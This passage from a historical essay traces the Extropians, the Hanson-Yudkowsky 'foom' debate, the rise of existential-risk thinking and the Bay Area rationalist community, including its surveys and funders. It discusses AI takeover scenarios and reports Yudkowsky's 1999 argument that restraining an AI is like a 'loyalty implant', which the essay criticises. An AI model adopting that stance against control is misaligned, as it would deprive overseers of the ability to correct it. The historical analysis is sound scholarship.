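Hanson had questioned Yudkowsky's theory long before their 2008 debate. He invited 34 people, including More, Bostrom, Drexler and Kevin Kelly, to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and in September 1998 the discussion moved to the Extropians list. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two claims, neither of which requires a sudden explosion: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and it would bring forms of progress that people would find harder to understand.

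Yudkowsky wanted to argue about explosive growth in a specific AI design because he thought the alternative was "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. On 11 September Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's and that his analysis was hard to follow. Hanson had already identified Yudkowsky's belief in "a few big wins" as the main disagreement.

By 2008 Hanson himself expected enormous growth. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes an article in which he counted perhaps five eras of growth, including hunting, farming and industry. Growth in each new era was 60 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. If the world economy now doubles every 15 years, another such change would make it double every three weeks to three months. On his blog, Hanson complained that the published article was too bold, because his last draft had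 said only that such a change "may" come.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed over who would control the growth. Their blog posts from late 2008 appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means very rapid self-improvement. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

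Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

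Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far a winner can pull ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if early success makes later success easier, and it shrinks if competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily.

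Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity explained why human brains came to dominate the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Better software helped the team but didn't improve their brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that does its thinking.

Yudkowsky also objected when Hanson treated one competitor's dominance as "unfriendly". Yudkowsky thought a mind more powerful than any other could be friendly if it had good values and did not order people about. An Extropian who distrusted all central power had reason to worry about such a mind even if it was kind.

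### Where spontaneous order enters

Hanson's argument from Engelbart resembles More's argument about the shopkeeper, since both depend on knowledge scattered among many people. Hanson also expected competitors to copy what worked, as More had expected people to copy successful ways of changing themselves. Hanson could have learned this from the Extropians, but as an economist he would have met Hayek's ideas anyway.

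Yudkowsky's forecast requires one project to gather or rediscover enough of that knowledge by itself. This conflicts with More's belief that no amount of computing power would let a planner match a market. The conflict is only partial because, to win, an AI project would only need to become better than everyone else at designing AI, which might take much less scattered knowledge than running an economy.

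Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, places such differences in a longer history. She studied cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence in mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards, and distinguishes three kinds of posthuman future:

| Future | What brings it about |
|---|---|
| Promethean | Individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves through technology |
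| Spontaneous | Markets that order knowledge scattered among many people |
| Scalar | Rational decisions that add up individual interests over the long term |

Taillandier relates all three futures to attempts to rebuild liberalism after the Second World War. The early Extropians combined the Promethean future with the spontaneous one, and Hanson's side of the debate mostly reflects the spontaneous one. Yudkowsky is harder to place because in 1996 he wanted to remake human minds, which is Promethean, but a single AI that acts for everyone's benefit is closer to the scalar future. If Taillandier is right, Yudkowsky could reject the market as a model for AI and still draw on liberal ideas.

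### The two forecasts in December 2026

So far Hanson has been right about how widely AI would spread. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, and the best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind. Much of these models' ability also comes from training on text by millions of people, which fits his emphasis on accumulated small insights. But the faster economic growth he predicted has not arrived, and world output still takes many years to double.

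Yudkowsky was right that AI would play an important part in its own development. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research, so the feedback is much stronger than in Engelbart's laboratory. But the companies still need large staffs and enormous numbers of chips, and none has moved far ahead of the others.

The disagreement is now about how much a lead of a few months is worth. At the pace of the past few years, rivals can catch up. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Hanson's own list gives some reason for concern, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, which are harder for rivals to copy.

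## How existential risk replaced technological optimism

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as fast as possible. By the end of 2002 he thought nobody, including himself, knew enough to start building it. Nick Bostrom came to a similar worry in a different way. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

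Both men kept the transhumanist hope that people could become much more than they are, but they lost confidence in the usual approach of moving quickly, letting people try things and correcting mistakes afterwards.

### A childhood on the side of technology

Yudkowsky (2008) describes his early outlook in *Raised in Technophilia*, one of a series of essays about his own errors. He remembers his father saying that the present system would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to environmentalists who expected the Earth to run out of resources. He came to see history as a long fight in which scientists and engineers raised living standards while their opponents resisted smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth.

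He especially distrusted people who took the middle position that technology was good if properly regulated. He suspected them of wanting praise for their caution, or of secretly hoping to regulate technology out of existence.

Like Max More, he uses the FDA as an example. He cites an estimate that the agency's slow approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. His version of the argument improves on More's because it counts both kinds of harm. But a reader objected in the comments that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because the FDA would never approve them.

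This kind of comparison works only if each mistake does limited harm. Yudkowsky mentions thalidomide, a drug sold in 50 countries that left about 10,000 children with malformations. People could still withdraw the drug and test later ones more carefully. If a single mistake could kill everyone, the average results of past technologies would be a poor guide to whether to take that risk.

Yudkowsky first had doubts in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts said that defending against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and some imagined impenetrable walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and that people couldn't even secure computer networks in which they controlled every bit. By the end, he had noticed that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. Drexler had already warned in 1986 that attack would be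 easier than defence.

But Yudkowsky did not slow his plans to develop AI. He decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to pursue them.

### What the old messages show

Yudkowsky's memory of his own past is uncertain. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he writes that he can't stand reading his old work, that people who were present have already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure what order things happened in. Readers can check some of his account against the archive of the Extropians list.

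In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the list on 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that superhuman minds might take people apart for spare atoms because it was efficient. He was still sure these minds would be ethical. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater", and said his commitment to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities varied between 0 and 90 percent.

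By 1998 he had seen that superintelligence could be a danger to people, but he did not think this was a reason to wait. His later account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of the 2008 essays, is therefore a little too simple. There he writes that he had assumed all movement towards superintelligence was good, "without a hint of danger".

He explains why in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), where he reconstructs an argument he had made in 1997:

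1. Life may or may not have a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility can't affect any decision.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though nobody knows what it is.
4. Humans have failed to discover the meaning, so they need a superintelligence to do it.
5. If the superintelligence then kills everyone, either this is the right thing to do or nothing is right or wrong.

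On this reasoning, even a 1 percent chance that life has a meaning would settle the matter, because the other 99 percent is multiplied by a value of zero. The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that any mind intelligent enough to work out what is right would feel bound to do it. A machine could understand morality perfectly well and still pursue some other goal, and it could kill everyone even though that would be wrong.

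Yudkowsky gave up this assumption gradually. On 6 November 2000 he told the list that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about making AI friendly, mostly because he had taken objective morality for granted.

Yudkowsky had also objected on libertarian grounds to controlling an AI at all. In early 1999 he wrote that stopping an AI, for its owner's benefit, from acting on what it knows was morally no different from a government ruling that every child needs a "loyalty implant". This argument applies the Extropian idea of autonomy to software, and by its reasoning much present-day AI safety research would be a form of oppression. The comparison is less convincing if an AI has no wishes until its designers give it some, because the designers then have no earlier wishes to override.

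Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out a design for a benevolent AI. He later described this work as a contingency plan in case his moral theory was wrong. By 2001 he had dropped his 1999 idea of a huge open-source AI project but still wanted his institute to start programming as soon as it had enough money.

By the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky was using the term "existential risk", which was evidently in circulation before Bostrom published his definition. He used it to argue for speed. He accused Bill Joy of treating a 60 percent risk and a 20 percent risk as the same total disaster. If every course is dangerous, it makes sense to choose the least dangerous, and Yudkowsky thought slowing down would increase the danger. His concern about extinction made him cautious only after he changed his mind about what an AI project was likely to produce.

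### "I'm not ready"

That change came in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Yudkowsky reconsidered what his 1997 AI proposals would have done and concluded that they would have been fatal. He credits this conclusion to a new understanding of optimisation, the process of steering the world towards a target. People could live well in only a tiny share of possible outcomes, so an AI with a badly chosen target would almost certainly produce a different one.

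He also stopped comparing himself with his rivals. He had assumed that the most careful project deserved to go ahead, but even the best project may not be good enough. He decided that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe, and that he had to say "I'm not ready to write code". He recalls that this was humiliating to admit among AI researchers, who respected people with a working program or at least a start-up.

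Yudkowsky's new rule is a strict form of the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back a technology that may do serious harm until someone shows it is safe enough. He could apply the rule to AI and reject it for medicines without contradiction, since a bad drug leaves survivors who can learn from it. But the rule protects nobody if one laboratory follows it and another goes ahead.

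Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar objection in the comments on the essay. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AI faster without knowing that the outcome is good. Both were right, which suggests that a careful developer needs some way to make its competitors wait.

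Yudkowsky now wants a treaty for this purpose, but for years he saw no useful role for governments. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, from September 1999, he warned that people who campaigned for a law against nanotechnology would end up with a bill regulating every advanced technology. Bill Hibbard, a critic at the University of Wisconsin, quotes him as expecting in 2001 that any AI rules from Congress would be "completely unworkable". In May 2003, a few months after his reversal, Yudkowsky was still challenging supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make the Singularity safer. Hibbard replied that his case for regulation rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without it, not on confidence in any particular rule.

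In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) still found Yudkowsky contemptuous of regulation, and asked whether Yudkowsky's institute intended to take over the world before governments could react. Two years later, Yudkowsky wrote that the technophiles' warnings about regulation were "more or less correct". By then he had also lost much of his faith in scientists and private industry. He therefore feared AI at least five years before he supported government control, so a change in his politics can't have caused that fear.

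### Bostrom's break with Extropian politics

Bostrom's disagreement with the Extropians began with the movement's image and politics. *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998), sent to the Extropians list on 2 February 1998, introduced the new World Transhumanist Association (WTA), whose stated aim was to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". The following month, in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, Bostrom (1998) asked for comments on a draft that called for serious study of future technologies and their long-term consequences.

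The separation was friendly. Natasha Vita-More congratulated Bostrom, who mentioned in his reply that Anders Sandberg had made the picture on the new website. In an April message, *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), Bostrom recalls that he used to define transhumanism as the view that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limitations. An anarchist and a social democrat could both accept that definition. The association was still small. In *WTA Update 3*, Bostrom (1999) reported 466 members in February 1999, up from 275 the previous October.

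The political differences became clearer over the following years. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) uses published writings and the Extropians' archive to compare Max More and Bostrom in a history of transhumanist ideas about world order since the First World War. More wanted to change individual behaviour and criticised all formal political organisations, even libertarian parties. Bostrom came to want states and companies to coordinate, and accepted strict regulation where he thought it necessary.

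Their views on genetic enhancement show the difference. More had wanted to leave it to parents. Bostrom thought a libertarian approach was less suitable for reproduction than for other matters, and wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. He also doubted that the market's "invisible hand" would preserve leisure and play if they gave no competitive advantage.

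Bell and Taillandier also find that both men hoped to escape the irrationality of ordinary politics and relied heavily on experts. Bostrom later imagined a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, which might be run by a superintelligence and could enforce agreements between countries. More's theory of spontaneous order left no place for such a body.

Taillandier's companion essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative ideas of the posthuman future. Transhumanists at various times expected revolutionary change, hoped for gradual improvement through ethical enhancement, or wanted above all to preserve intelligence and civilisation. "Conservative" here describes a wish to protect something valuable, and people who hold that view can still want enormous technological change.

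These studies are good evidence about prominent writers, but they can't show how quickly ordinary members changed. In Hughes's 2002 poll, most of the Extropians who replied were still libertarians or anarchists.

### Why markets and trial and error are not enough

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks challenged More's trust in trial and error. People can learn from a failure only if some survive it. Bell and Taillandier quote Bostrom's view that humans have no "evolved biological and cultural coping methods" for disasters that destroy the species, because no one could have learned from an earlier one.

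He also thought markets would spend too little on protection. If a company spent $10 million to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of the eight billion people alive on average, at about $12.50 each. But the company can't charge everyone on Earth, and people who haven't been born can't pay. A competitor that doesn't spend the money can sell its product more cheaply.

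Bostrom concluded that only international cooperation could stop dangerous technologies from spreading. He thought that if one country threatened everyone's survival, the need to prevent extinction would override the usual moral rule against violating its sovereignty. Bell and Taillandier note that Bostrom acknowledged Drexler as a predecessor on this point. This acknowledgment is much better evidence of Drexler's influence than the similarity of their arguments, and it connects the nanotechnology debate directly to the study of existential risk.

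Bostrom also proposed differential development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Drexler's plan to build active shields before anyone could release replicators was an early example.

A follower of Hayek could reply that governments also learn by trial and error. An international agency would have no more experience of extinction than a company has, and it might ban the wrong thing. Bostrom's answer was partly to make people wiser, including by improving forecasting. That would help but not solve the problem, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction after the event. The case for relying on experience is strongest when small accidents come first and are similar enough to the large one to teach people how to avoid it.

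### "Astronomical Waste" in numbers

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" explains why a utilitarian who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible should care so much about extinction. It begins with the case for faster technological progress. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that colonising the local supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, one second earlier would allow more than 10^29 additional human lives. By that measure, hardly any charity could do as much good as speeding up technology.

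But speed matters much less than survival. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable. The expected number of good years is then:

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × (1 billion − years of delay)

If the risk is 20 percent and nobody delays, the expected total is 800 million years. If people wait ten million years and this reduces the risk to 19 percent, the total is 0.81 × 990 million, or about 802 million, so the delay is just worth it. As a rule of thumb, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years, which is 1 percent of a billion.

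The result depends on the assumption that waiting reduces the risk. If the risk stays at 20 percent, the same delay leaves 792 million years, eight million fewer than with no delay. If waiting lets a more reckless developer get ahead and raises the risk to 21 percent, the total falls to about 782 million. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's values but thinks AI poses no special danger should therefore want it as soon as possible. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that delay increased the risk, so by the same calculation he should have wanted to hurry too.

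How long a delay is justified also depends on whose lives count. The researcher Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing, estimated that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young, which is at least 36.5 million a year. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If a safe superintelligence would also end the deaths de Grey counted immediately, avoiding that risk would justify a delay of only about two years.

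This helps explain the January 2026 debate between More and Yudkowsky. More's point about deaths from old age is a strong reason to hurry if future generations don't count. But if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a long delay that makes AI much safer.

Counting the distant future makes the result depend on guesses about very small changes in risk. On the billion-year assumption, reducing the risk by one in a million would be worth a thousand years of delay, yet nobody can estimate the risk from AI anywhere near that accurately. Gleiberman, following the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, objects that such arguments start with a speculative "if" and end with an urgent "then", which draws money and attention away from present problems. This is a serious objection to using the calculation to rank policies precisely. It has less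 force if the risk is 10 or 20 percent, because preventing extinction would then be urgent even without counting anyone in the distant future.

A permanent ban is also very different from a long delay, because most of the future that Bostrom values would be lost if people never built advanced AI and never left Earth. His definition of existential catastrophe therefore includes permanent stagnation, even if nobody dies. In 2015 he said it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence.

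### Was safety a rebranding?

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp when she wrote her paper, thinks the change was largely strategic. She argues that transhumanists made their project respectable by presenting it as humanitarian work, at first to save lives and later to protect future generations. In her account, effective altruism then became a "Trojan horse" that attracted people with causes like malaria nets and led them to AI. She calls the technique inoculation, in which advocates admit a technology's dangers in advance so that critics find it harder to oppose.

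One of her main pieces of evidence is a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, the sociologist who reported the poll of Extropians. He advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. She also notes that both movements wanted superintelligence, space colonies, human enhancement and prediction markets, and that leading effective altruists built explicitly on Bostrom's work.

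The archive supports part of her case. In October 1998, Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce wrote in *WTA Update 2* that transhumanism "needs to become utterly mainstream". The campaign for respectability was therefore deliberate, and it began about four years before Hughes's paper. But Bostrom and Pearce were open about what they wanted people to accept. They advised members to win the battle for minds in coffee rooms, and thought that just mentioning the word "transhumanism" often enough could do a lot of good.

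The dates are harder to reconcile with the idea that the fear of extinction was part of the campaign. According to *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021), British biologists were worrying about human extinction in the 1920s, and Bostrom published an article in 1999 on whether probability could predict when the last human would be born. Drexler had warned of runaway replicators in 1986. In 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that superhuman minds might use them for spare atoms, a warning poorly suited to improving the movement's image. He was also writing to fellow enthusiasts, who didn't need to be convinced that transhumanists were responsible.

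Yudkowsky did not follow Hughes's advice either. Hughes wanted transhumanists to embrace government action, but Yudkowsky was still attacking proposals for AI regulation in 2003. The institute he founded was still advertising the benefits of AI in 2002, the year he became convinced he wasn't ready to build it. Gleiberman herself quotes its appeals for donations from that year, which promised that superintelligence would help with cancer, AIDS and world hunger.

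Gleiberman's account of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted in the long run is better supported. Both kept hoping for a posthuman future when they began to worry about extinction, which readers who hear only about safety could easily miss. But sincere people also choose their words to persuade others, so to show that the concern was mainly a tactic, she would need evidence that the two men didn't believe in the danger. Yudkowsky's messages to other Extropians suggest that he did believe in it.

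Her description of the movement has also become less accurate since 2023. She wrote that effective altruists thought it wrong-headed to halt or ban work on superintelligence, and quoted Nate Soares as saying in 2018 that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt. Soares could consistently hold both views if he wants the halt to end once people know how to build AI safely, because on Bostrom's figures even a delay of several centuries would lose almost nothing.

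## The Bay Area rationalists: reasoning, communal living, money and politics

Yudkowsky blamed his early confidence in superintelligence on bad reasoning, and he expected other intelligent people to make the same kind of mistake. From 2006 he wrote about how to avoid such mistakes on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson ran with support from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In 2009 he moved to a new forum, LessWrong. He hoped that people who learned to reason better would also see why AI was dangerous.

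### Rationality as a practice

Rationalists try to hold each belief as a probability and to use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to change it when new evidence arrives. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease. A test detects 9 of them but also gives a positive result for 8 percent of the healthy people, or about 79. Only 9 of the 88 positive results are correct, so someone who tests positive has about a 10 percent chance of being ill. People who forget how rare the disease is tend to guess a much higher figure.

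The community also has shorter rules. In LessWrong's 2022 annual survey, two answers tied for first place as the most important lesson members had learned, according to *2022 Survey Results*. "Making beliefs pay rent" means keeping only those beliefs that tell a person what to expect. "Conservation of expected evidence" means that if seeing something would strengthen a belief, not seeing it must weaken the belief at least a little. For example, a manager who would take complaints as a sign of a bad product can't also take a lack of complaints as a sign of one.

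Members also practise calibration. A well-calibrated person is right about 70 percent of the time when she says she is 70 percent sure. In 2011 the survey asked when Isaac Newton published his *Principia*. Respondents were on average 34 percent sure of their answers, and 42 percent were right, so the group was slightly underconfident overall. But *2011 Survey Results* reports that 29 percent of those who claimed to be 100 percent sure were wrong.

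A single question is a poor test of overconfidence, because almost anyone will seem overconfident if the question is harder than it looks. A commenter on *2012 survey results* made this point after members did badly on a question about the year Thomas Bayes was born.

Four questions in the 2024 survey asked people to trade extra intelligence, money, LessWrong and AI models against one another in a circle. If a person's exchange rates are consistent, multiplying them around the circle gives exactly 1; otherwise, someone could in theory make money by trading with that person around it. Many answers were badly inconsistent, though differences in wording between the questions may explain part of this.

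The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which opened in Berkeley in 2012, taught the ideas in workshops lasting several days. One of its techniques is goal factoring, in which a person lists everything she wants from an activity and looks for a better way to get each part. In the 2024 survey, people who had attended a workshop reported being more comfortable with goal factoring than people who hadn't. But the survey included only about a dozen attendees, who rated themselves, and people who enjoy such exercises are more likely to sign up. The surveys therefore offer little evidence that the training works, though they don't rule it out.

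### From better reasoning to AI safety

CFAR was also a direct route into AI safety. It ran summer programmes with Yudkowsky's institute from 2015, and in late 2016 its leaders announced that AI safety would be its new focus. People who came to CFAR for help with procrastination could get to know several people who worked on the danger from AI.

Most readers never attended a workshop, but their survey answers suggest that the forum had a similar effect. One member used the 2011 data to compare people with strong and weak ties to the community, based on how long they had been there, how much of Yudkowsky's writing they had read and how highly other users rated their posts. In the 822 usable answers, members with strong ties were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest threat to humanity. They also gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more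 than 90 percent of people.

This could be persuasion, or people who already feared AI may have stayed longer and read more. Yudkowsky's opinions had an advantage on the forum from the start. In 2009, 114 people chose between his version of the Singularity and Hanson's, and three quarters preferred Yudkowsky's, according to *Survey Results*.

In the 2011 survey, 43 respondents, or 4 percent, worked in AI. In 2024, 41 did, or 15 percent of a much smaller group. It is hard to tell whether the share rose because more members went into AI or because other people stopped answering the survey. Jobs in AI also became much more common during those years.

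Many people read rationalist writing without sharing its main fear, existential risk from AI. In 2011, 18 percent of LessWrong members worried about an engineered pandemic and 17 percent about AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who ran the early LessWrong surveys and now writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has the largest rationalist audience today. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents. When the blog asked them about existential risk from AI, 43 percent were somewhat or extremely worried and 35 percent were not very worried or not worried at all, according to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*.

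### What is countercultural about the community

Rationalists are known for their private lives as well as their opinions. Many of those in Berkeley and Oakland live in group houses, where friends share the rent, meals and sometimes childcare. Some have several romantic partners, experiment with drugs that might help them think, or arrange to have their bodies frozen after death.

The surveys show that most readers of LessWrong live more conventionally than this:

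- **Relationships.** In 2011, 13 percent preferred polyamory, which means having several loving relationships with everyone's agreement. By 2024 the figure was 20 percent, but only 6 percent had more than one partner. A person with one partner can still be polyamorous if the partner is seeing someone else.
- **Housing.** In 2024, 19 percent lived with roommates and 40 percent with a partner or spouse. The question did not separate a rationalist group house from an ordinary shared flat.
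- **Meeting other members.** In 2023, 12 percent said that seeing other rationalists in person was part of their everyday life, and 73 percent said it was not.
- **Cryonics.** In 2011, 47 people, or 4 percent, had signed up to be frozen. In 2022 there were five, or 3 percent.

Unusual habits were more common among the most active members. In 2012 a commenter looked at the hundred or so users with the highest scores on the forum. Of these, 24 percent preferred polyamory, compared with 13 percent of all survey respondents. About 15 percent took modafinil, a prescription drug that keeps people awake, at least once a month, compared with 4 percent overall. Several people at the centre of the community had not heard of that year's survey, because they met their friends in person and rarely visited the site. The surveys may therefore understate how unusual life was in Berkeley.

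In *The Origin of Tech Species*, a conversation about the ideas behind the technology industry, the journalists Keep and Douglas place the earlier Extropians in the Bay Area's "existing counterculture lineage". They mention discussions of LSD and polyamory on the Extropian mailing list, but they don't trace how its members became interested in either. But the movement began in Los Angeles, and people posted to the list from many countries.

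In three cases there is better evidence of borrowing. The word "polyamorous" goes back to a 1990 article by Morning Glory Zell-Ravenheart, a leader of the Church of All Worlds, a neopagan group that had settled in California. Rationalists who use the word have taken at least their vocabulary from the counterculture. But the church took its name and many of its ideas from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where science fiction readers could have found them without any contact with the counterculture.

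The second case is the human potential movement, which grew up in the 1960s around places such as the Esalen Institute on the Californian coast. People went there for workshops that were supposed to make them more honest, aware and fulfilled, which sounds much like CFAR. Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist, had worked with Carl Rogers, one of the psychologists who inspired the movement. CFAR taught Gendlin's method of "focusing", in which a person pays attention to a vague feeling in the body until she finds words that fit it. Rationalists also repeat a short passage of his about facing the truth, which four people in 2023 named as the lesson they used most. CFAR did borrow from a psychologist close to the movement, though its teachers could have learned the method from his books.

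The third case begins before the counterculture. "The map is not the territory", a favourite saying on LessWrong, comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish nobleman who fought in the First World War. He concluded that people's institutions had fallen dangerously far behind their science, and he spent the rest of his life trying to teach better habits of thought. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson took up the saying, and Stewart Brand greatly admired Bateson. The rationalists and the Whole Earth network therefore share an intellectual ancestor, whom each could have found independently.

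There is much less evidence that the rationalists' communal living descends from the counterculture. The New Communalists moved to the country to escape the industrial economy, whereas rationalists moved to one of the most expensive cities in America to be near each other and near technology jobs. Sharing a house there saves a lot of money, which gives people a reason to do it regardless of their views on the 1960s. The community's main ritual, a winter gathering called Secular Solstice, began in New York rather than the Bay Area. In 2023, 18 percent of survey respondents had been to one.

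Most rationalists have been white men, like the elite that Turner saw around the *Catalog*. In 2009, 96 percent of LessWrong respondents were men, and 94 percent of those who gave their race were white. In 2024, 92 percent were male at birth and 78 percent were non-Hispanic white. The technology industry also employs mostly educated men, so this similarity would probably have appeared without Brand's influence.

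### Harmful splinter groups

A few small groups on the edge of the community have done serious harm. Outsiders call the most violent one the Zizians, after its leader's online name. Some of its members had attended rationalist events but came to see the main rationalist institutions as corrupt, and in 2019 they protested in masks at a CFAR alumni gathering. Journalists have linked the group to six deaths, including that of a Border Patrol agent in a shoot-out in Vermont in January 2025.

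Other accounts describe psychological harm. In 2021 a former member of Leverage Research, an organisation with many rationalist members, wrote that colleagues who lived and worked together had examined one another's minds for hours and become frightened of imaginary mental influences. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, tried to explain such cases in Asterisk magazine in 2025. Brennan argued that Yudkowsky's essays attract people who hope to learn a better way of thinking and help save the world, and who may follow anyone who seems to offer that. The worst groups, Brennan wrote, were isolated and spent their time discussing psychology instead of doing practical work.

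*Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) includes cult-like communities among the descendants of the Extropians' mailing list. The evidence that these communities descend from the Extropians is weak. The Extropians mostly argued by email, and a member who disliked the argument could stop reading. A person who gets her home, job and friends from the same small group can't leave so easily. The communes Turner describes had this problem too, as have many religious groups, so the danger seems to come from the living arrangement.

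Members do joke about being a cult. The 2022 survey asked whether LessWrong was one, and 10 percent said yes while 27 percent said maybe. The question came shortly after one about strangers in hooded robes, so the answers probably reflect members' sense of humour more than how they live.

### Who paid for AI safety

The first important donor was Peter Thiel, a libertarian and co-founder of PayPal. In 2006 he offered Yudkowsky's institute $100,000 in matching funds, and he helped pay for its conferences. The institute lists about $1.6 million in total donations from his foundation. In 2008 he also gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build independent communities at sea, much as Bell had once hoped to do.

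Thiel, a libertarian with Extropian interests, kept the institute going with his gifts when few others would, but he may not have shared its fears. Its conferences also promoted the hope of superintelligence, and he may have been paying for that. He later lost interest, and in lectures in 2025 he attacked people who want to slow AI down. Someone in the 2012 survey described LessWrong as "a sinister instrument of billionaire Peter Thiel", but the site did not end up serving his views.

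Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was more clearly persuaded by the arguments. He read Yudkowsky's essays, arranged to meet him in 2009 and then began to give money. He later co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and one at Cambridge. He is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $34 million in 2025, mostly to work on AI. He has also funded some of the companies he worries about, investing early in DeepMind and leading the first large investment in Anthropic.

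Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the largest funder, was at first a sceptic. In 2012, while running the charity evaluator GiveWell, he wrote a long post on LessWrong explaining that he would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute because he thought its arguments were weak and its record poor. Over the next few years he came to think that the danger from AI was serious, partly through conversations with people in effective altruism. By then he was running Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

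| Date | Recipient | Grant from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $500,000 |
| 2016 | CFAR | About $1 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $2.1 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million |
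| 2020 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $7.7 million |

Yudkowsky's institute received about $14 million from these grants, nearly nine times what Thiel had given it, but the largest sums went to a company and a university. In early 2025 the funder offered a further $40 million for technical research on AI safety, open to people with no connection to the rationalists.

Karnofsky's public change of mind is better evidence of the rationalists' influence than the grants alone, because he explained his reasons both before and after it. It also shows that their arguments could convince someone who thought little of their institute. Moskovitz has given heavily to the Democratic Party, so a liberal replaced a libertarian as the main funder, while the fear of AI behind the funded work stayed much the same.

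### A field that outgrew the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described the result in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into an "epistemic community", meaning a network whose members agree on what the important problems are and on what counts as knowledge about them. The article examines four places where this happens:

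- online forums and career advice
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive
- safety research itself
- competitions that offer prizes for good ideas

Each of these can strengthen the others. A student might read a forecast on a forum, ask for career advice, enter a competition and end up doing research that future forecasters cite. The authors think this makes it easy to mistake agreement inside the network for independent confirmation.

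Their study is good evidence of how the community recruits and trains people. It is less useful for judging whether the community is right, since climate scientists and doctors also have shared training, conferences and funders. Outsiders can check at least some of the community's claims by comparing the dates it forecasts with what happens.

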